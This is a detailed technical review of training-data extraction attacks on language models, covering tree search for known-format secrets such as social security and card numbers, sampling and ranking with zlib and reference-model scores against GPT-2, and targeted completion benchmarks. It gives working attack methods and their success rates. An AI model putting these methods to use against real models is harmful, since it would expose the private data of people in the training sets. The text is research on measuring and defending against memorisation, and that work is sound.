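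Searching in batches removes the guarantee that the first complete string found is the likeliest, because a batch can contain a complete string along with an incomplete one that has a shorter path and might lead to a likelier secret. Carlini and colleagues compensated by counting the rounds the search needed to find its first complete string, running it for the same number of rounds again, and returning the likeliest string found. This doubles the number of rounds and makes a miss less likely, but does not rule it out.

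*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on pretrained language models, describes an exact search from translation research that is guaranteed to find the most likely translation. The search uses the probability of each complete translation it finds as a cut-off. Once it has found one with a probability of 1 in 5,000, for example, it can drop every partial translation that is already less likely than that. It finishes when there are no partial translations left to extend.

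### How many queries the search needs

Carlini and colleagues report that the search took 100,000 queries to find a nine-digit number that the model had completely memorised. Elsewhere, comparing models with different exposures, they report that it needed only 10,000 queries once exposure passed 30. Trying all billion values would therefore take 10,000 to 100,000 times as many queries, and the saving grows with exposure.

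The search's advantage over trying every value is much larger for longer secrets. In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, Carlini (2019) reports that the search used tens of thousands of queries to recover sixteen-digit card numbers and eight-character passwords that the models had memorised well. The search does not make a weakly memorised card number easier to find.

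### The exposure at which recovery begins

Carlini and colleagues also used the search to check that a secret with high exposure can be extracted. They planted a random two-word phrase, one of about 2^30 possibilities, in the financial news a varying number of times. They trained many models until they reached the same accuracy on unseen text, then tried to recover the phrase from each one. They always succeeded when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

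These exposures come from the fitted curve, which also explains roughly where the threshold falls. With 30 bits of alternatives, an exposure of 30 means that about one value in the whole set would score as low as the planted phrase by chance. The expected number falls to one half at 31 and one eighth at 33, where the phrase is very likely to rank first. A phrase just below 31 should occasionally rank first too, but none did in this experiment.

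The threshold applies to an attacker who accepts only the top-ranked string. When Carlini and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly with one planted nine-digit number, the number ranked first in 80% of the runs and within the top ten in all the others. An attacker who let the search run until it returned ten strings would have found the number every time, but would have needed another way to tell which was real.

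### Ten real secrets in the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues also ran the search on their Enron models, one for each employee who had emailed a social security or card number. Before training, they had removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and emails to the whole company, which left between 1.7 and 5.7 megabytes of text per person. The search recovered three of the ten secrets, each in under an hour:

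| Kind of secret | Maximum exposure | Recovered, by exposure | Not recovered, by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number (9 digits) | 29.9 | 32 | 10, 13, 13, 16, 22 |
| Card number (16 digits) | 53.2 | 48, 52 | 29, 36 |

The search recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 but not a card number with an exposure of 36, because there are far more possible card numbers. The social security number ranked first, while about 145,000 other card numbers ranked ahead of the one being sought. The social security number with an exposure of 22 was also closer to recovery than the card number, since only about 240 others ranked ahead of it.

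The recovered card numbers do not fit this arithmetic exactly. An exposure of 48 implies that about 35 other numbers were likelier under the model, yet the search found the right one. The exposures are estimates from the far end of a fitted curve, and an error of a few bits would explain the difference.

Repetition explains only part of the pattern. The recovered social security number appeared three times in its sender's emails and the card number with an exposure of 52 appeared twice, but another social security number that appeared twice had an exposure of only 13. One employee's messages contained three card numbers, once each. Their exposures were 29, 36 and 48, so the model had memorised one far better than the others.

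### What the search needs

The search depends on a known format. Without one, the tree has no fixed depth, and because every added token lowers the likelihood, a short common phrase will nearly always rank above a long secret. Partial knowledge of the format also matters. In one test on a nine-digit number that the model had only partly memorised, exposure was 6.1 for someone who knew nothing of the surrounding text and 7.5 for someone who knew the five characters on either side. In models trained on numbers with hyphens in the usual social security format, exposure was 9.5, and with a hyphen between every two digits it was 11.1.

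The search also needs token probabilities, which supply the lengths of the branches. If a service returns probabilities for only some tokens, the search cannot rank strings that continue with an unlisted digit. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to look for repeated text. A string with a probability of 0.36 would soon stand out, but one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about once in 100,000 attempts, and the attacker would have no way to recognize it as the real secret.

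The search also takes many queries even when it works well. At 1,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries would take more than three months. If the model has barely memorised the secret, the search can need almost as many queries as brute force.

The models in these tests were also small, and most were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Recurrent models memorised more than others of the same size. Among models of about 620,000 parameters trained on the financial news, the planted number had an exposure of 35 to 38 in the recurrent models and 18 to 24 in the convolutional ones, which read text through a sliding window. By the threshold above, the search would have recovered the number from the recurrent models but not from the convolutional ones.

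The search needs only next-token probabilities, so it also works on transformers, the design behind current language models. According to *Making the Most of your Model*, researchers have usually found the most likely output of a transformer translation model after examining fewer than a million partial translations. But a sentence has few plausible translations, and the search takes longer when an input allows many plausible outputs.

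Researchers have since repeated the Enron test on far larger models without any tree search. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The attacker asks the model to fill in the personal details blacked out of an email. With LLaDA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses recovered exactly from 1.4% to 40.5%, and the share of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. This attacker has the rest of the message on both sides of the gap, which is much more context than a short phrase before a number.

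## Sampling text freely and ranking it against a second measure

An attacker who knows neither the format of a secret nor the words around it cannot use a tree search to find it. Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 from this position in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, aiming to recover any training text at all. They generated 600,000 texts with the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters), ranked the texts with several scores, and checked a selection of the top-ranked ones. GPT-2 suited them because its training data came from public web pages, so nothing they recovered would be secret. OpenAI had also never released the dataset, so they could not unintentionally fit the attack to it. Later researchers have reused both the attack's design and its scores.

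### A first attempt with raw perplexity

The simplest version of the attack uses no prompt. The program gives the model only the special token that marks the start of a text, then picks each next token at random from the 40 most probable until the text is 256 tokens long. Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 texts this way and sorted them by perplexity.

The texts with the lowest perplexity included the complete MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Both were real copies of training data, but the model had seen them a great many times. The attack also found Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people, which had probably appeared many times too, but it found nothing that was likely to be rare.

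The sampling was part of the problem. A model given no prompt mostly writes texts that are likely from the first word onwards, so it repeatedly produced the same material. Several hundred of the 200,000 texts were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines.

The ranking also failed. Most of the low-perplexity texts that were not training data repeated one phrase over and over, such as "I love you". Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model gives the next repetition a very high probability, so the average surprise per token falls towards zero. Text that counts from 1 to 100 has the same effect.

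### Three ways of sampling

Carlini and colleagues kept plain sampling as one scheme and added two others to get more varied text.

One of them raises the temperature at the start of each text. A language model computes a raw score *z* for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature *t* divides the scores first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

At *t* = 1 these are the model's usual probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 10 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. Sampling at that temperature gives the text an unusual opening, as intended, but continuing at 10 would make the text depart from any memorised passage it entered, because every token would be close to a random choice. The program therefore lowers the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens and samples the remaining 236 from the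 model's usual probabilities.

The other scheme gets its variety from existing web text. Carlini and colleagues began each sample with five to ten tokens from 50 megabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some openings on real pages are so unlikely that the model would hardly ever produce them unprompted, even at a high temperature. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training pages by following links on Reddit, so using a different source made the openings less likely to come from the training data. Some overlap was still possible, but an opening of at most ten tokens could reveal very little training text.

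### Four corrections to the ranking

Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2's score with a reference score to separate memorised text from text that is merely easy to predict. A candidate is suspicious if it is much more predictable by GPT-2's score than by the reference. In the formulas below, *P* is the perplexity under the largest GPT-2 model, and a lower result always means the text is more suspicious.

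**A smaller model.** OpenAI had trained smaller versions of GPT-2 on the same data. A smaller model has less room to store rare passages, but it has learned the common ones and is just as prone to repetition. The score is

$$\frac{\log P(x)}{\log P_{\text{small}}(x)}$$

Carlini and colleagues compared the likelihood GPT-2 XL assigned to each sample with the likelihood from a smaller model, first GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) and then GPT-2 Medium (345 million). They conjectured that the largest model memorises some text that the smaller ones do not. A model trained on entirely different data would also work for the comparison, since two models trained on different data are unlikely to memorise the same rare text.

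**A file compressor.** The reference need not be a neural network. The compression program zlib shortens a file by replacing strings that recur in it with references to their earlier occurrence, so repetitive text compresses to almost nothing. With *Z*(*x*) as the compressed size in bits, the score is

$$\frac{\log P(x)}{Z(x)}$$

The numerator is an average per token, while the denominator is a total for the whole text. This doesn't affect the ranking here because every sample has 256 tokens. If lengths varied, the score would favour longer texts, and the numerator should be the total log-perplexity instead.

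**The same text in lower case.** If the model has memorised a headline with its capitals, changing them to small letters should make the text much more surprising. The score needs no second model:

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{lowercase}(x))}$$

**A sliding window.** A memorised passage can sit inside text that the model made up. Suppose 50 memorised tokens carry 0.2 bits of surprise each and the other 206 carry 4 bits each. The average is about 3.3 bits and the perplexity about 9.6, which would attract no attention. Over the memorised stretch alone, the perplexity is 1.15. The score is therefore the lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens:

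$$\min_i\; P(x_i,\dots,x_{i+49})$$

This is a correction for position only. It has no reference score, so a repeated phrase still ranks high.

The made-up figures below show how comparing three 256-token texts against a reference reverses their ranking. The forum page is the one an attacker would want to find.

| Text | Log-perplexity, largest GPT-2 | Perplexity | Log-perplexity, GPT-2 Small | Size under zlib | Ratio to GPT-2 Small | Ratio to zlib |
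|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", repeated | 64 bits | 1.2 | 70 bits | 200 bits | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Memorised forum page | 256 bits | 2.0 | 768 bits | 4,000 bits | 0.33 | 0.064 |
| Common software licence | 26 bits | 1.07 | 30 bits | 4,000 bits | 0.87 | 0.0065 |

The repeated phrase ranks above the forum page by perplexity. Both ratios reverse that order, because GPT-2 Small also gives the phrase a high likelihood and zlib compresses it well. The zlib ratio leaves the licence at the top, because zlib isn't trained on web text and finds no repetition in the licence. The ratio to GPT-2 Small moves the licence down, because that model has also learned it.

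### What the attack found

Carlini and colleagues paired three sampling schemes with six scores (perplexity alone, the two smaller models, zlib, lower case and the window), for 18 combinations. For each one, they removed near-duplicates, treating a text as a duplicate if it shared at least half of its three-word sequences with another. They then picked 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked texts, with more from the top of the list than from the bottom. Their formula selects all of the first ten texts and draws half of the 100 from the first 250.

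Four researchers then divided up the 1,800 texts, inspected each one and searched the web for it. They counted a text as memorised if a non-trivial part of it matched a web page exactly. Because a matching page might not have been in GPT-2's training data, they sent all 1,800 texts to OpenAI, whose staff searched that data for the three-token sequences in each suspected passage. The staff confirmed a passage if all of its sequences occurred close together. This check could not find memorised texts that the researchers had overlooked, and because the match was loose, it could wrongly confirm a few texts.

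The result was 604 different memorised texts, about a third of those inspected. The number of memorised texts in each batch of 100 varied widely:

| Ranking score | Plain sampling | Decaying temperature | Web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Sliding window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
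| Ratio to lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Different texts in total | 191 | 140 | 273 |

On plain samples, perplexity alone found 9 memorised texts in 100, and dividing by the zlib size raised that to 59. Web openings improved the results for every score and helped perplexity most, probably because text that starts from a varied opening is less likely to fall into repetition. The decaying temperature produced the fewest memorised texts, but the other two schemes found none of the same ones. The totals for the three schemes add up to exactly 604, the number of distinct texts found, so no text turned up under two schemes.

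The zlib ratio found the most memorised text, but mostly news headlines, licences like the one in the made-up table, and repeated forum or wiki text. It found only one high-entropy string, meaning a long random-looking sequence such as a software-generated identifier. The ratio to GPT-2 Small found 13 such strings and the ratio to GPT-2 Medium found 10. These strings are the clearest sign of memorisation, because no one could predict them. An attacker looking for private data would therefore do better with the ratios to the smaller models than with zlib, although fewer of the top-ranked texts would be memorised. The lowercase ratio tended to find text with odd capitals, such as headlines and error logs.

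News was the largest group among the 604 texts, with 109, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Another 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Some of the texts each came from a single web page. One contained the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation, and another was a random string of 87 characters that appeared ten times on its page. The other single-page strings that Carlini and colleagues list appeared more often.

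### Later tests of the reference scores

*AttenMIA* repeats the web-seeded attack on GPT-2 with an automated check in place of manual inspection. The attack generated 14,000 continuations, and a program measured how much each overlapped with the real continuation on the web page that supplied its opening. Across the 1,000 continuations with the most overlap and the 1,000 with the least combined, the zlib ratio had a correlation of 0.32 with overlap, compared with 0.07 for the lowercase ratio and 0.05 for the ratio to GPT-2 Small. The paper's own classifier, which uses attention activations, had a correlation of 0.48.

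Zlib did best among the older scores in both studies, but overlap with one page is a poor measure of memorisation. It misses passages copied from other pages and counts an alphabetical list of countries, one of the paper's top-ranked examples, as memorised. GPT-2 Small's perplexity tracked the overlap slightly better than the largest model's did (−0.26 against −0.21), which suggests that overlap is higher for text that any model predicts easily. If so, a score designed to discount such text would do badly on this measure.

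A stricter test shows how much the results depend on the reference model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the training data. The institute's released model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference. They measured the chance that a document from the training data would score as more suspicious than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for a useless score.

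For documents inserted once, scores that used no reference model, including zlib, stayed within 0.07 of that 0.5. The ideal reference model raised the figure to 0.767, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, it still caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. An attacker would never have this reference, but a model trained on the same data in a different order gave 92% of its advantage.

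The two tests measure different things, so these figures can't be compared directly with the much better 67 in 100. Banaei and colleagues scored documents chosen without regard to whether the model had memorised them, and most documents seen once affect a model only slightly. Carlini and colleagues scored text that the model had written itself and inspected only the most extreme cases. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, their test began to detect most of them, at the same false-alarm rate, somewhere between four and eight insertions.

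They also found a weakness in comparing two models. Scientific papers that they had never inserted became about 0.06 bits per token less surprising because the model had trained on more papers of that kind. Insertion accounted for only about 0.03 bits. A reference model that has seen less of a subject than the target will therefore make unseen texts on that subject look memorised.

### Why 604 is a loose lower bound

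Carlini and colleagues inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 texts they generated with GPT-2 and found 604 that contained memorised training data, or 0.1% of the full set. They call this total an extremely loose lower bound on what the model had memorised.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, replaced manual inspection with an automatic search. They prompted GPT-2 with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred word for word in nine terabytes of public training sets. They found 165,628 different 50-token strings. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier attack's, because one long copied passage contains many 50-token strings and the new search generated about six and a half times as much text. But these differences are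 far too small to explain the gap. The search must also have missed some copies, because the nine terabytes were a substitute for GPT-2's real training data.

The same experiment indicates how much the ranking helps. Only 0.135% of the tokens that GPT-2 generated belonged to a 50-token copy of training text, so an attacker reading unranked output would have to read hundreds of pages for each find. With the best combination of sampling and score, two out of three selected texts contained memorized training data. The comparison is only approximate because the criteria differ. Anyone who holds the training data can skip the ranking and search the data for the output directly.

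In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled text from OLMo 2 to recover data used to fine-tune it. They estimate that string matching undercounts the recovered examples at least tenfold compared with a measure of similarity in meaning. However, that measure also accepts a maths problem with some of its numbers changed.

### Repeating the attack on newer open models

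Nasr and colleagues ran the same procedure on nine models with public training data. The share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token copy of training data ranged from 0.16% for the smallest GPT-Neo model to 1.44% for RedPajama 7B. They also tested how much free sampling misses. Several hundred billion tokens of free sampling from GPT-Neo 6B recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 sequences that the model reproduces when an attacker supplies the real opening. Sampling also recovered 618 sequences that the test with real openings missed.

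The most recent repeat is by Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. They sampled three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B, and searched for every output in the full training collection, which is about six trillion tokens for OLMo 3. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's 10,000 outputs contained a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a real training document, only 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs did, depending on the model and collection.

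The 41.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it is the kind of text that the first attempt on GPT-2 produced. Of the 100 long matches from OLMo 3 that Barmina and colleagues examined, 72 were code or coding exercises. Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, also produced rare text, with 6.6% of its unprompted outputs containing a long stretch that occurs only once in the training data. An attacker without the training data would still need a ranking to find those outputs.

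### The same model with a different prompt

How much a model appears to have memorised depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with the digits of pi, which are on so many web pages that they raise no privacy question. They tried several prompts and two ways of generating the continuation:

| Prompt | Method | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| "3.14159" | Greedy decoding | 25 |
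| "3.14159" | A search similar to beam search | 500 |
| "pi is 3.14159" | Greedy decoding | 799 |
| "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" | Greedy decoding | 824 |

Adding two words to the prompt recovered more digits than using the better search. Someone who tried only the setup in the first line of the table would have concluded that GPT-2 had memorized 25 digits.

Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised texts by prompting the model with openings from the web, but supplying the same opening again did not reliably reproduce any of them. When they supplied everything the model had written before the memorised passage, it reproduced nearly all of them with high probability. They could also extend text they had already recovered, and extended one snippet of source code to a complete file of 1,450 lines. Finding a memorised passage depends partly on luck, because the random choices in sampling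 have to lead the model to a point where that passage is likely. This is another reason why the number of passages found understates how much the model has memorised.

Barmina and colleagues found that newer models produced a 50-token copy in under 1% of outputs when prompted with everyday sentences, and in 1.4% to 2.8% when prompted with sentences close in subject to the training data. Both rates are far below the rate for real openings.

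Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, took the openings of 50,000 web passages and measured the probability that Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2 gave to the next 32 tokens, first after the opening alone and then with a related or an unrelated document in front of it. The added document pushed some passages above their threshold for extraction, but pushed more below it. Nearly all the changes were in passages already close to the threshold, and they became rarer as the opening grew from 32 to 128 tokens. The threshold was a probability of about one in nine million, so a passage that only just met it would take millions of attempts to appear. The prompt therefore matters most for weakly memorised text, and a test with one fixed prompt will miss some of it.

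### Tracing low-perplexity passages to their source

The attack on GPT-2 started from the idea that text to which the model assigns very high probability may be training data. Researchers can check how often that is true when both the model and its training data are open. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, prompted Pythia 6.9B with short quotations from 160 Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography, and generated five continuations for each. They then searched the Pile, Pythia's training data, for every run of six tokens in the output in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9.

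Of 4,701 such runs, 41% occurred in the Pile. The share was 67% for drugs and 25% for nuclear physics, which Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute to the large amount of biomedical text in the collection. About 20% of the runs had few enough matches for a person to review them all. The other matches were mostly stock phrases, legal notices and web-page code.

Some of the remaining 59% may be search failures, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could miss matching passages. Some of the matches it did find probably come from the prompt rather than from memorization, since the prompts were taken from the Pile and 21% of the runs repeated part of the prompt.

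A six-token match is too short to show copying. Barmina and colleagues checked sentences that they knew were absent from the training data and found that these still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, so we would expect six-token matches in ordinary writing. Nasr and colleagues compared later news articles with large training sets and found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that figure to set their threshold of 50.

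## Completing a known opening and ranking the candidate endings

For the attack on GPT-2, recovering any training text was a success. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants a particular document and already has its first lines, perhaps because part of it leaked or someone published a copy with private details redacted. The attacker gives the model this prefix, samples several suffixes and keeps the one with the best score. In the standard test, the prefix and suffix are 50 tokens each, and only an exact copy of the whole suffix counts as a success.

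Targeted extraction is easier to study than free sampling because the tester knows the true ending. A program can compare each result with that ending without searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text. Researchers can change the sampling method or the ranking score and measure how the success rate changes.

### The Training Data Extraction Challenge

Most of this work uses the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public benchmark hosted by Google Research that targets GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The benchmark contains 100-token passages that each occur exactly once in the Pile, split into a 50-token opening and a 50-token ending. According to *ETHICIST* (Zhang, Wen and Huang, 2023), only one ending follows each opening in the Pile, so each opening has one correct ending.

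The benchmark's designers kept only passages that GPT-Neo reproduces exactly when given enough of the preceding text, which may be more than 50 tokens. Success rates are therefore higher than they would be on passages picked at random. In the test by Cooper and colleagues, the much larger OLMo 2 32B completed only 0.74% of the Wikipedia passages from its training data. The benchmark's success rates are useful for comparing methods, but they can't be used to estimate how much of the Pile an attacker could recover.

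A 100-token sequence that occurs only once in the training data may still have many near-copies there that differ, for instance, in their line breaks or comment marks. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) includes two probable examples among its successful extractions, a Sun Microsystems copyright header and the text of a common software licence.

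### Better sampling, measured against two baselines

Yu and colleagues tried about a dozen changes to the attack on 1,000 of these passages, most of which affected how the model generates the endings. They started from a procedure that samples each token from the ten most probable and ranks the finished endings by perplexity.

When the opening is known, a low temperature works better than the high temperature that the attack on GPT-2 used to get unusual openings. At a temperature of 0.3, a token with probability 0.9 against a single rival at 0.1 rises to more than 0.999, so the sampler rarely strays from a passage the model has memorized. Nucleus sampling has a similar effect because it samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. A total of about 0.6 worked best. Beam search improved sharply when it kept two partial endings instead of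 one, but keeping more than two helped little.

Yu and colleagues also combined predictions from several context lengths. Training software packs texts into blocks of fixed length, so the model may have seen a passage cut at a different place from where the attacker's prefix begins. For each next token, they ran the model on the text so far and on versions without its first one, two or three tokens, then averaged the four predictions. This helps with a common failure, in which one wrong token makes the rest of the ending wrong. To catch endings with only one or two wrong tokens, they also tried a look-ahead, which scores each token partly by how well the next one follows from it.

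| Change | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with two partial endings | 37.0% | 50.6% |
| Temperature of 0.3 | 37.0% | 48.9% |
| Automatic tuning of five sampling settings | 37.0% | 49.4% |
| Several context lengths combined | 19.5% | 47.4% |
| Look-ahead | 19.5% | 36.7% |
| Ranking: bonus for very confident tokens | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| Ranking: perplexity divided by zlib size | 37.0% | 37.1% |

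Yu and colleagues measure some changes against a baseline success rate of 19.5% and others against 37.0%, for the same model, so the reported improvements are not directly comparable. They report that combining context lengths improved the result by 143%, which is correct relative to 19.5%. Relative to 37.0%, the improvement would be 28%, and the final rate is slightly below what a lower temperature achieves alone. Look-ahead nearly doubles the 19.5% baseline but does not reach 37.0%. These results therefore do not support their claim that combining context lengths is by far the most useful trick.

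The tricks' gains were also not additive. Adding two-beam search, automatic tuning or the best new ranking rule to combined context lengths gave between 46.5% and 46.8%, slightly less than combining context lengths alone. Of the new ranking rules, only the bonus for confident tokens made a noticeable difference. Yu and colleagues concluded that how the attacker generates endings matters more than how the attacker ranks them.

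### Eleven ranking scores compared

By 2025, researchers had proposed many new scores for membership inference, and some had done very well on other benchmarks. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether these scores pick the right ending more often. They took 1,000 passages from the challenge, generated 20 endings for each with the sampling settings that Yu and colleagues had tuned, and ranked each set with eleven scores. Their attacker sees the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

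The simplest score is the likelihood of the suffix *s* after the prefix *p*. For tokens *s*₁ to *s*₅₀ it is

$$\text{Likelihood}(s\mid p)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\log_2 \Pr(s_i\mid p,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The score is the ending's log-perplexity with the sign reversed, so the most likely ending ranks first. All endings have 50 tokens, so ranking by total or average log-likelihood gives the same order.

Min-K% looks only at the hardest tokens. Its premise is that a model that has memorised a passage should not find any part of it very surprising. Al Sahili and colleagues took the fifth of the tokens with the lowest probabilities, ten out of 50, and averaged their logarithms. With *T* as the set of those tokens, the score is

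$$\text{Min-K\%}(s\mid p)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\log_2 \Pr(s_i\mid p,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

S-ReCaLL, which Al Sahili and colleagues introduced, measures how much the prefix helps. It divides the log-perplexity of the suffix on its own by its log-perplexity after the prefix:

$$\text{S-ReCaLL}(s\mid p)=\frac{\text{log-perplexity}(s)}{\text{log-perplexity}(s\mid p)}$$

Suppose one ending has 40 bits of surprise on its own and 8 after the prefix, while another has 200 on its own and 10 after the prefix. Likelihood ranks the first ending higher. S-ReCaLL divides the surprise without the prefix by the surprise with it, which gives the first ending a score of 5 and the second a score of 20. The second ranks higher because its text is almost impossible to guess without the prefix. The formula printed in the paper inverts this fraction, contradicting the description beside it.

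The other scores include the zlib and lowercase scores from the attack on GPT-2. This table gives the share of the 1,000 openings for which each score ranked the true ending first, averaged over five trials:

| Score | What it rewards | Right ending first |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | High probability for the least likely fifth of the tokens | 51.0% |
| S-ReCaLL | A prefix that makes the ending much less surprising | 50.9% |
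| Likelihood | High probability for the whole ending | 50.8% |
| ReCaLL | A change in likelihood when unrelated, unseen text comes first | 50.8% |
| High confidence | Likelihood, with a bonus for tokens above 0.9 | 50.4% |
| Con-ReCaLL | A difference between putting training text and unseen text first | 50.4% |
| Zlib | High likelihood for the compressed size | 50.1% |
| SURP | High probability for tokens where the model was confident of another | 49.1% |
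| Outlier-robust | Likelihood, with extreme tokens replaced by the average | 49.0% |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K%, rescaled by the spread of probabilities over the vocabulary | 47.3% |
| Lowercase | A penalty when the capitals disappear | 43.7% |

The best score beat plain likelihood by 0.2 percentage points. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, S-ReCaLL led by the same margin, 49.2% to 49.0%. The bonus for confident tokens, which had gained 3.6 points for Yu and colleagues, did not help here.

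The lowercase score's poor result may depend on how Al Sahili and colleagues computed the score. Zhang and colleagues compared the lowercase score with perplexity on the same benchmark and got nearly equal results, 51.5% and 51.3%.

Larger models reproduce far more of the passages, but the choice of score matters as little for them as for small ones. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models trained on the Pile:

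| Model | Parameters | Likelihood | Best of the eleven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 62.5% | 62.5% |

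Even these small leads overstate the advantage an attacker would get. The last column shows whichever score did best on each model, but which score does best varies by model, and an attacker would have to choose one in advance.

The number of candidates matters more than the score used to rank them. GPT-Neo 1.3B was right 45.0% of the time with a single sampled ending, which left nothing to rank. Ranking by likelihood raised this to 49.7% with five endings, 50.8% with 20 and 51.1% with 50, with no further gain at 100. With the lowercase score, the success rate fell from 45.5% with five endings to 42.3% with 100, because each extra wrong ending was another chance to pick badly.

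### Why plain likelihood is hard to beat

In free sampling on GPT-2, dividing each text's score by its zlib-compressed size raised the yield from 9 memorised texts in 100 to 59. The same correction does not improve the ranking here because twenty endings of one opening share its subject, style and length. If one is predictable boilerplate, the others usually are too, so the correction changes every score by about the same amount.

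Sampling the candidates from the model also favours ranking by likelihood. An ending with a probability of 0.3 will almost certainly appear among 20 samples, but one with a probability of 0.01 will appear only 18% of the time. Low-probability true endings, which a more sophisticated score might rank higher, are therefore mostly missing from the pool. If a true ending in the pool has a probability above one half, no other ending can outrank it, since the probabilities of all possible endings add up to one.

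Zhang and colleagues measured how often the attack fails because it ranks the endings wrongly. They first trained 100 artificial input vectors that go in front of every opening and make GPT-Neo more likely to complete training passages. Training them requires the model's weights and thousands of known training passages. Together with a new way of ranking the endings, the vectors raised the success rate from 51.3% to 62.8%. The researchers then sampled 100 endings for each opening. The right ending ranked first for 63% of the openings, was in the top three for 68%, and was among the 100 samples for 69%. A perfect ranking would therefore have corrected the result for only 6% of the openings. For the other 31%, none of the 100 samples was the right ending.

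Ranking by likelihood sometimes places a wrong ending above the true one. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the true ending was less likely overall than a wrong one, yet the model produced the true one in 74 of 100 samples. Every token in the true ending had a probability of at least about 0.45, while the wrong ending contained one token at about 0.1, and their sampler leaves out most tokens that unlikely. An attacker can also judge endings by how often each recurs, which doesn't require token probabilities, as Mao and colleagues did with Evo 2.

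### Confirming the chosen ending

The attack returns an ending for every opening, whether or not the model has memorised the correct one. On the benchmark, about 49% of these endings are wrong. Most of the wrong endings are fluent and plausible, and an attacker without the training data cannot tell which they are. The error rate would be higher for ordinary documents, since the benchmark favours extractable passages.

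After choosing one ending per opening, the attacker must decide which of them to believe. This requires comparing endings of different openings, and likelihood is less suited to that than to ranking endings of the same opening. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ending made of common words can score much higher than one made of rare words, even if both are correct.

Al Sahili and colleagues took the top-ranked ending for each of the 1,000 openings, rescored these endings with each of the eleven scores, and tested how well each score separated the right endings from the wrong ones. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which Banaei and colleagues also used for whole documents. The curve plots the share of right endings accepted against the share of wrong endings accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen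 right ending scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score that does no better than chance gets 50%.

On this task, likelihood reached 82.6%, Min-K% 83.9% and S-ReCaLL 87.9%. S-ReCaLL probably does well because it measures each ending against its own predictability, which cancels the difference between common and rare words. ReCaLL and Con-ReCaLL, which replace the true prefix with generic text, reached only 68.8% and 67.6%, although both had outperformed earlier methods on a popular membership-inference benchmark. Min-K%++ was nearly useless, at 55.7%.

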